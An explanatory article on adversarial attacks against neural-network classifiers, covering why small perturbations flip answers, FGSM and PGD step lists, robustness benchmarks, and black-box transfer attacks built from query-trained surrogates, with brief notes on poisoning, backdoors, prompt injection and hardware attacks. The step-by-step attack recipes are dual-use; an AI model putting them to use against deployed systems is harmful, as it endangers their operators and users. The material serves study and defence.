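# Algorithmic vulnerabilities in deep learning that persist across hardware and deployment platforms

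## What makes a weakness algorithmic?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers on examples until the function can do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Companies run these networks in data centres, phones, cars and cameras. Attackers can make a network fail by exploiting a mistake in the software around it, a physical property of the chip, or the function that the network learned. Weaknesses in the learned function tend to persist on whatever device runs the network. The two most important are that a tiny, deliberate change to the input can produce a wrong answer, and that a person who controls part of the training data can control part of what the network learns.

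### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write the output y of a neuron with inputs x as

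y = activation(Σ weight · x + bias)

In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces a class score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score becomes the output. A decision boundary separates the inputs classified as "cat" from those classified as "dog", and the two scores are equal along it. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker has to move the input across such a boundary.

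Training sets the network's weights using a loss function, which measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer on a given example. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent. After training, the weights are fixed, and using the network (inference) only means calculating its output with those weights. An attacker can still use the gradient, because the same calculus can show which parts of the input to change.

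### From the trained weights to a product

Developers mostly train networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers on graphics processors, and then shrink the trained network. Quantization stores the network's numbers or computes with them at lower precision, for instance as 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 values. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an extreme form, the binarized network, in which weights and activations take just two values and a one-bit logical operation replaces each multiplication. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero to save memory and computation. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, and it may reorder sums, which alters the last digits of the results. Finally, the chip goes into a product, where a camera or microphone supplies the network's input and other software acts on its output.

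A deployed model is a function f(x; θ, h), where x is the input, θ is the trained weights, and h is the platform, meaning everything between the weights and the output. A weakness is algorithmic if it persists when θ is fixed and h varies.

The definition must be limited to platforms that compute the function faithfully, since a broken chip that labels every picture "cat" is immune to small changes of the input. Suppose that moving from a reference platform to a new one changes no class score by more than δ, and that an altered input gives the wrong class a lead of more than 2δ over every other class on the reference platform. The wrong class still wins on the new platform, because its score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ. The error therefore persists on every platform whose scores stay within δ of the reference, though an error with a smaller lead may disappear.

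Engineers rarely know δ. They check that a compressed network stays accurate on a set of test images, but this does not bound the scores for inputs that an attacker designs. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a weakness persists. They also have to check whether θ has changed along with h, because developers often retrain a network after pruning it or train it with quantization in mind. If both have changed, a difference in vulnerability could come from either.

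### Weaknesses of the code and the chip

Security engineers sort flaws by how abstract the faulty part is. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses four levels: the configuration of one machine, the implementation (the program itself), the protocol by which programs communicate, and the algorithm. It has no level for hardware. For a neural network, three levels are simpler: the algorithm (the learned function), the implementation (the code and its settings), and the hardware.

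A buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, is an example of a weakness at the implementation level. The program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Programmers can fix the faulty code and release a new version without changing the weights of any network that runs on the library.

Hardware weaknesses are more varied. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight such flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. The damaging ones hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A single flip cut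 the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by 56% to 80%. SecurityWeek reported that in the worst case accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

The attacker must be able to run programs on the same card as the victim. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting memory, which detects or repairs many flips, was off. Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that Lin's team tested only one card. These limits all concern h. The attacker overwrote θ on one machine, so copies of the same network elsewhere kept the right weights.

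Leakage is also a hardware weakness. The power a chip draws depends on which transistors switch, which in turn depends on the numbers it is processing. An attacker can measure the power with a probe, work out the power trace that each candidate value of a weight would produce, and keep the value that best fits the measurement. Security researchers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, used running time and power to recover both weights and inputs from networks on microcontrollers, and *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights from Nvidia's small Jetson boards.

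The timing leak that Maji and colleagues exploited is not algorithmic, although their attack worked on floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks. An algorithmic weakness persists in every faithful implementation of a network, but code that takes the same time for every weight closes this timing channel without changing θ or any answer the network gives.

The third case is a malicious circuit, or hardware trojan. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) considered an attacker somewhere in the chip's supply chain, such as a dishonest factory. The attacker picks a trigger input, computes the values it produces inside the network, and searches for a small set of neurons whose outputs, if changed, would lead to the answer the attacker wants. Extra circuitry makes that change when the trigger's internal values appear. In networks that read handwritten digits,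 Clements and Lao needed to tamper with only 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, on average, and neither the weights nor the results on the test data changed. A clean chip and a compromised one with the same θ therefore agree on every test image but disagree on the trigger, so agreement on test images cannot establish that a platform is faithful.

Some attacks cross these levels, for example by using a compression step to switch on behaviour hidden in the weights. The three-way division is still a good first way to sort faults, because it indicates who could repair them: the people who wrote the code, made the chip or trained the network.

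### Why a patch does not fit

The clearest official statement of an algorithmic weakness is Vulnerability Note VU#425163, published in March 2020 by CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The note concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent and places the vulnerability "in the algorithm". The formal definition does not refer to any chip, compiler or number format. Training is meant to find the weights that minimise the expected loss, and in practice it finds a good approximation, θ̂. The fitted network f(θ̂, ·) is vulnerable because an attacker can take an input x with label y and find an x′ that differs from x by less than ε but receives an arbitrarily different label y′.

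Read literally, the definition claims too much. It allows any ε, but class scores normally vary continuously with the input, so any x not exactly on a decision boundary has some small neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. The useful claim is that this neighbourhood is often much too small. CERT/CC also ties the flaw to gradient descent without showing that a different training method would avoid it. CERT/CC's evidence was a record of successful attacks: altered audio that speech recognition transcribed as the attacker chose, spectacle frames that made face recognition name the wrong person, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla change lanes. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

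CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds inputs altered by an attack to the training data, along with ordinary layers of protection around the network. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection against them.

Spring and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the note, asked what would happen if such flaws entered the CVE system, the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. Much of security practice depends on these identifiers. Organisations scan their machines for listed flaws and normally fix them by installing a patch that removes the vulnerable code or by retiring the system. With a neural network, nobody knows which lines of code to change, because the program correctly computes a function that itself has bad properties.

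There is a precedent for giving a flawed algorithm a CVE identifier: MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, has one because it allows two different files to have the same fingerprint. But a standards body is responsible for MD5's specification, and no one has that responsibility for gradient descent. Spring and colleagues also compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, which has well-known errors and well-known ways of using it safely. They knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so an identifier for the flaw would remain open for an unknown length of time on practically every system with a neural network. When they scored the flaw on the standard severity scale, it received the maximum of 10.0, which they took as a sign that the scale was unsuitable. Several of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to treat the flaw as a general category of weakness,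 like "buffer overflow", rather than as one vulnerability awaiting a fix.

In 2019 Apple closed a listed vulnerability in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by improving the machine-learning models. A vendor can therefore ship a repair, but the repair is a new set of weights θ. Apple released no details, and stopping one reported attack is not evidence that the new weights resist others.

### The classes of attack

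Both CERT/CC texts date from 2020, but the 2025 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, is still cautious about defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2) states that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that some cryptography has. Many defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

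The guide sorts attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, by the stage when they happen, what the attacker controls and what the attacker aims to cause. The aim may be a wrong output (a violation of integrity), a loss of service (availability) or the exposure of information (privacy).

| Class | Stage | What the attacker uses | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Altered inputs, sometimes built from queries | Integrity |
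| Data poisoning | Training | Control of part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Training data, and later an input with the trigger | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | Training | Control of the model's parameters | Integrity or availability |
| Privacy attacks | Deployment | Queries to the model | Privacy |
| Energy-latency attacks | Deployment | Queries to the model | Availability |

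For generative systems such as chatbots, the guide also covers direct prompting attacks, in which the user writes the malicious instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material the system retrieves. It excludes attacks on the deployment platform, which it treats as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

Most of the table concerns the learned function. Evasion depends on the function's sensitivity to its input, and poisoning depends on its sensitivity to the training data. Energy-latency attacks fit less well because the time and power needed to process an input depend on the chip as well as on θ. Attacks with the same aim can also target different levels. An attacker may extract the weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, which exploits the hardware, or by reconstructing them from the model's answers to chosen queries, which requires no physical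 access.

The guide also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the weights and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works from the model's outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, and many result from a change of platform. For example, someone who downloads a public model and then attacks a product that contains a quantized copy knows θ but not h.

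### Two kinds of persistence

The input that the attacker built on the downloaded model may also work on the product, in which case the attack persists. If that input fails but a new one built for the product succeeds, only the weakness persists.

A classifier with two inputs can show the difference between a weakness and a particular attack on it. Suppose its score is 0.8·x₁ − 0.6·x₂, and a positive score means "person". The input (1, 1) scores 0.2, so it is classified as "person". An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.4 (the perturbation budget) changes it to (0.8, 1.2), which scores −0.08 and is no longer classified as "person". Now suppose another platform rounds the weights to the nearest half, giving 1·x₁ − 0.5·x₂. The original input scores 0.5 and is still a "person", but the attacked input scores 0.2, so the attack fails. The weakness remains, because (0.6, 1.4) is within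 the same budget and scores −0.1 on the rounded weights. On the original weights it scores −0.36, well past the boundary at zero, so it would have worked on both platforms if the attacker had used it from the start.

An experiment can also give the opposite result if the platform rounds the score to a coarse grid. The score is then flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on the gradient finds no direction in which to move. Adversarial examples found earlier may still work. This is called gradient masking, where the gradient is misleading but adversarial examples still exist. CERT/CC warned in its note that defences that only obscure the gradient or preprocess the input do not work against an attacker who knows about them.

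One successful attack, old or new, proves that the weakness is present on the platform tested, but a failed attack shows only that the particular input or search method did not expose it.

In practice, whether a weakness is algorithmic affects how much protection a change of hardware provides. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from two popular person detectors. As one remedy, they suggest infrared cameras with a detector trained on infrared images. The printed pattern would presumably not work against these. But the new detector would still be a neural network trained in the usual way, so it may have the same weakness. Spring and colleagues claim only that a pattern made of heat is harder to produce than a T-shirt.

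## Why can a small change to an input overturn the answer?

An infrared person detector will have the same weakness as an ordinary one if the two networks share its cause. The simplest candidate is that a network adds up a very large number of terms, so many tiny changes that shift the sum in the same direction can change it substantially.

### The worst change to a linear score

Take a classifier with n inputs that computes the score

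w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers "person" when the score is positive. An attacker adds a perturbation η, which changes the first input by η₁, the second by η₂ and so on. No single change may exceed the budget ε. The score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attacker makes the last term as large or as negative as possible, depending on the answer wanted. Each input contributes wᵢηᵢ to that term. The most it can contribute is ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Adding up the contributions gives

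largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), at η = ε · sign(w)

The opposite perturbation lowers the score by the same amount. Since x does not appear in the formula, the same perturbation is the worst case for every input.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this shift grows with the number of inputs. For n inputs whose weights have average size m, the shift is εmn, so doubling n doubles the shift, although each input still changes by no more than ε.

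Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the weights are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. The average absolute weight is 0.05, so the absolute weights add up to 50. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 can therefore move the score by up to 0.03 × 50 = 1.5.

Ordinary scores vary by much less than that. They centre on zero, because the positive and negative weights balance. Each input has a variance of 1/12 and the squared weights add up to about 3.3, so the standard deviation of the score is √(3.3/12), or about 0.53. Roughly two thirds of ordinary scores therefore lie in a band about 1 wide. A shift of 1.5 is nearly three standard deviations, enough to carry more than 99% of inputs across the boundary at zero. (This ignores the fact that inputs cannot go below 0 or above 1, which would reduce the shift by only about 1.5%.)

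Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05. The number of inputs matters too, because the largest shift an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the score's standard deviation grows only with √n. With 10 inputs of this kind instead of 1,000, the largest shift would be 0.015 against a standard deviation of 0.053, and few answers would change.

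Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from white to black, but people could still read the digits easily.

### Two ways to attack a network

The score of a neural network is not linear, but close to any particular input the gradient supplies a linear approximation. If J(θ, x, y) is the loss for input x with correct label y, then

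J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

where ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. The last term has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same argument gives the best perturbation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the correct label.
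2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, holding the weights fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to x, and cut back any value outside the valid range.

FGSM finds the exact worst case for the linear classifier but only approximates it for a deep network. Even so, with the same budget of 0.25, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of test digits. The network's average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, with a perturbation no bigger than the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

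FGSM measures the gradient once and then takes a single large step. If the gradient changes along the way, part of that step goes in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the gradient again after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update from step t − 1 to step t as

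δᵗ = proj(δᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δᵗ⁻¹), y)))

where δ is the perturbation so far, L is the loss, α is the step size and proj is the operation that keeps the perturbation within the budget. The attacker does the following:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ⁰ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input x + δ.
3. Move every input by α in the direction of its sign.
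4. Reset any change larger than ε to exactly ε, keeping its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Bartoldson and colleagues used ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) and a step size of α = 2/255. They ran 10 steps to make adversarial examples for training and 40 to test a network. A pixel can cross its whole allowed range in eight steps, so even 10 are enough to recover from a bad starting point. On the linear classifier, PGD and FGSM end at the same perturbation because the sign of the gradient never changes. Both methods need the weights, but an attacker without them can compute the gradient on their own model, called a surrogate.

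### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, whereas researchers had first suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose nearly linear units because they are easier to train, and small effects then add up as they do in the linear classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues had other evidence besides the success of FGSM. When they moved one image of a 4 steadily further in the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples did not sit in tiny isolated pockets. An attack on a group of twelve networks with different random seeds still produced an error rate of 91.1%, which ruled out random quirks of individual networks as the cause. They also attacked a much less linear model, a radial basis function network,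 whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Deeper models of that type might have been more accurate, but the researchers could not train them well.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network had more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

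This refutes the strict reading, but a path can cross many regions and still climb fairly steadily if the bends are slight. FGSM would hardly work as often as it does if the gradient at the original image did not help predict what happens a short distance away. The linear explanation has a bigger gap, which is why training produces such sensitive weights. A network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists small perturbations, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

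If the linear explanation is right, an attack built on one platform should still work on another as long as most of the weights keep their signs. Suppose a very poor platform reversed the signs of a random 10% of the weights in the 1,000-input example. The old perturbation would push the wrong way on those inputs, and its effect would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. An attacker who knew the new signs could restore the full 1.5 with a new perturbation. Only a platform that shrank the weights relative to the ordinary spread of scores, or made the function much less linear, would reduce the weakness itself.

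### Do networks rely on fragile patterns?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns, such as the shape of an ear, survive small changes to the image. Others predict the label well in ordinary images but are too faint for a person to notice, and an attacker can erase or reverse them without exceeding the allowed change to the image. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features.

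To test this, they altered training images slightly so that an existing network assigned them to a different class, then labelled each image with that class. A photograph of a dog, altered just enough for the network to classify it as a cat, was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set would look mislabelled. In one version, the visible object did not help predict the label, so a network could learn only from the fragile patterns, called non-robust features. Networks trained on data with only these features still classified ordinary images well, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which is otherwise critical of the theory.

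Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained only robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that ordinary training produced a meaningful degree of robustness when done on this set, but not on the others. Because only the images differed, this is good evidence that the data affect robustness.

What the fragile patterns are is less certain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. If it cannot, they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, they would be harder to remove without losing useful information.

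*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples may not use predictive patterns at all. It calls these "adversarial bugs", weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Any network trained on the same data will tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack that uses them should survive the small numerical changes of a new platform, and the weakness should return even if engineers retrain the network from scratch for the new chip. A bug depends on the exact position of the decision boundary, so a slight shift could remove it and perhaps create another elsewhere. If many old attacks fail on a new platform, the move may therefore have disturbed the bugs without making the network any less reliant on fragile patterns.

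### Is there too little data, or are networks too small?

A network might also be fragile because its training data contain too little information to make it robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple model of data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

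A small calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each example has 1,000 input values, each averaging +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier uses the average of the training examples as its weights, after reversing the signs of those in the second class. The attacker may change each input value by 0.05.

| Training examples | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
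|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

Reaching 93% accuracy under attack takes about thirty times as much data as reaching it on clean inputs. With few examples, the learned weights contain random errors. These errors partly cancel when the model scores an ordinary input, but how far an attacker can shift the score depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the errors don't cancel. Even unlimited data would raise accuracy under attack only to about 94%, because the attacker can still remove half of the true difference between the classes.

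The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) points out that the size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed. It reports that the gap persists with nonlinear classifiers for the distribution Schmidt and colleagues studied.

The number of parameters may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit their training data closely and asked how smooth they can be. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For n training examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters, they proved that this rate is at least of the order of

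√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples of d numbers each, but the rate at which the model's output can change with its input is then at least of the order of √d, which is large for images. To keep that rate from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Ignoring constant factors, fitting them would take roughly 50,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly would take roughly 150 million.

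The proof assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that in high dimensions any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves a weaker bound of √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough for a smooth fit on some data. Both results are lower bounds that show when a smooth fit is impossible, but a network with plenty of parameters can still be very sensitive.

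Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far more data and larger networks help in practice. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using adversarial examples during training. They then fitted a formula to the loss. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reduces to

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The fit predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so this prediction extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten and could be badly off. Within the range they tested, though, both more data and more parameters helped, so shortages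 of each probably explain part of the weakness in networks that developers have already trained to resist attack.

If the weakness comes from too little training data, it should persist on any platform that runs the network faithfully, because moving the network to another chip adds no data. Schmidt and colleagues' result does not show whether a particular perturbation that worked before the move will still work. Under the argument from parameters, if pruning removes nine tenths of a network's parameters and the network still fits its training data, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about three. The true value may already be far above the bound and need not change, but the theory gives no reason to expect a smaller network to be safer.

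These explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, and fragile patterns and scarce data help explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. In all of them, the main cause is the learned function or its training.

### How robust are the best networks?

Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robust accuracy is sensitive to the attack's settings, and that gradient masking has produced misleading claims of robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two of them as versions of PGD and one, the Square attack, as black-box.

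RobustBench's reference network for ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the pixel range, the network's robust accuracy is 0.00%. *Beyond Accuracy* found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all networks without robust training.

The best networks do much better because they all use some form of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each dataset as of July 2026, beside the best clean accuracy of any ordinary network. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes.

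| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker can still overturn about one in five of the answers that the best network gets right. Progress has slowed. One of the first strong defences, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, and the leader in late 2020 reached about 66%. The current record and the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so later work may have achieved higher robust accuracy without appearing there.

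The last column compares networks of different designs, so it overstates the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network.

The record may be exaggerated. All three networks in the table use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after training and replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average. An attacker can then no longer use small variations around the average, but the gradient there also becomes zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. The method still helped against black-box attacks, and an attack designed around it lowered robust accuracy only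 slightly. On CIFAR-10 the same network scored 73.71% without the method, so the record is exaggerated by at most about 1.6 points unless a stronger attack also defeats the underlying network.

A robust accuracy of 100% is not a fair target either, because some altered images no longer clearly show the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. After three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify these images, the team judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. Excluding those images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The estimate for people was 96.46%, which generously assumes that they would correctly classify every image the network did.

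## Why does an attack on one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot read a product's weights can build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and then try it on the product. If the example also fools the product, it transfers. Transfer is surprising because two networks trained for the same task start from random weights and end up with quite different ones.

Transfer between models also helps predict whether an attack will still work when a network moves to a new platform. In the notation f(x; θ, h), two separately trained networks differ in θ, whereas two deployments of one network share θ and differ only in h. The deployments are usually far more alike, so if an attack works on a network that shares none of the original's weights, small rounding differences between platforms are unlikely to stop it. The argument is weaker if the platform changes the input heavily before the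 network receives it, or if engineers retrain the network for the new chip.

### How far past the boundary?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer between neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer. To find out whether transfer depended on the training images, they split the 60,000 images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network, the same size as the first, on the other half. Then they attacked the first network and gave the altered images to the other two.

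| Network tested | Errors with the smallest perturbation | Errors with an enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Different size, same training images | 26.2% | 98% |
| Same size, different training images | 5.9% | 43% |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical change per pixel was about 0.06 for the smallest perturbations and 0.1 for the enlarged ones. Random noise of either size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

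A search for the smallest perturbation stops just after the image crosses the first network's decision boundary. Another network's boundary may lie slightly further out, so fooling that network too would take a larger perturbation. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured this gap on MNIST, with distance defined as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the direction of an attack, the boundary of the attacked network was on average 1.64 from the image, and the boundary of a second network was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore cross both boundaries in a typical case, and the attack used 5. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of real images from another class.

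*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in ten copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 89.9% of PGD examples transferred from one copy to another. Only 3.9% transferred for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small perturbation. Making that attack aim for a confident wrong answer raised the rate to 82.9%, but also made the perturbations more than five times as large.

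An old attack that fails on a new platform may have been only just strong enough to work on the original one. Ravikumar and colleagues concluded that the random seed hardly matters, because transfer rates varied little between pairs of seeds. But changing the seed still stopped about 10% of the PGD examples on ResNet-18 and about 41% on another design, VGG11. Retraining a network for a new chip may therefore break many more attacks than converting its weights would.

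### Building a surrogate

The surrogate need not be a neural network. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared deep networks with four older techniques on MNIST:

- logistic regression, which computes a linear score for each class;
- support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples;
- decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixels;
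- nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar training images and copies their label.

Five models were trained for each machine-learning technique, each on a separate set of 10,000 images of digits. More than 94% of the adversarial examples built on one logistic regression model fooled another, as did at least 49% of those built on one deep network. Attacks also transferred between techniques. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples built on logistic regression, although a tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow. The deep network was the most resistant to attacks from other techniques, with an error rate as low as 0.82%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because perturbations built on decision trees were about a tenth as large as the others.

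An attacker who has neither the target's weights nor its training data can make a surrogate from its answers:

1. Send chosen inputs to the target and record the label it gives each one.
2. Train a surrogate on those inputs and labels.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to build adversarial examples.
4. Send these examples to the target.

Papernot and colleagues trained surrogate models that agreed with the target on more than 80% of labels, and they used the method against two commercial services with only 800 queries each. A surrogate made this way imitates the labels the deployed model produces, including any effect the platform has on them, so the attacker doesn't need to know what chip or number format the product uses. Attacks can even transfer between models built for different tasks. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of models that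 outline objects and models that detect them.

### Do models share the same weak directions?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their linear explanation partly to account for why attacks transfer. If two networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights from similar data, their gradients should point in similar directions, so a perturbation that follows one network's gradient should also work on the other.

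Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks. For most images, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, yet attacks transferred well. The researchers altered 100 images that all five networks had classified correctly, aiming to fool one network. The other networks then classified only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly. These perturbations were large, typically about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Perturbations of less than 2 steps fooled the network they were built for but transferred poorly.

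An attack can transfer between models whose gradients are almost at right angles, because slight agreement across very many inputs can be enough. Suppose the linear classifier from the previous section, with weights spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 and a budget of 0.03, has 150,000 inputs, about as many as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who knows the weights can shift the score by 225, while the standard deviation of ordinary scores is about 6.5. If a surrogate's weights have the same sizes but only 53% of them have the same sign as the target's, the two sets of weights are about 87 degrees apart. A perturbation built on the surrogate pushes the target's score the right way on 53% of inputs and the wrong way on 47%, so it keeps 6% of its full effect, a shift of 13.5 or about two standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to vary together, which makes ordinary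 scores vary more than this, so a real attack would need more agreement.

Liu and colleagues compared the networks' decision boundaries. They took a plane through one image, with the gradient of the network VGG-16 along one axis and a random direction along the other, and marked where each network classified correctly. The outlines of these regions matched well across networks. Only VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong answers close to the image. A small perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only one network.

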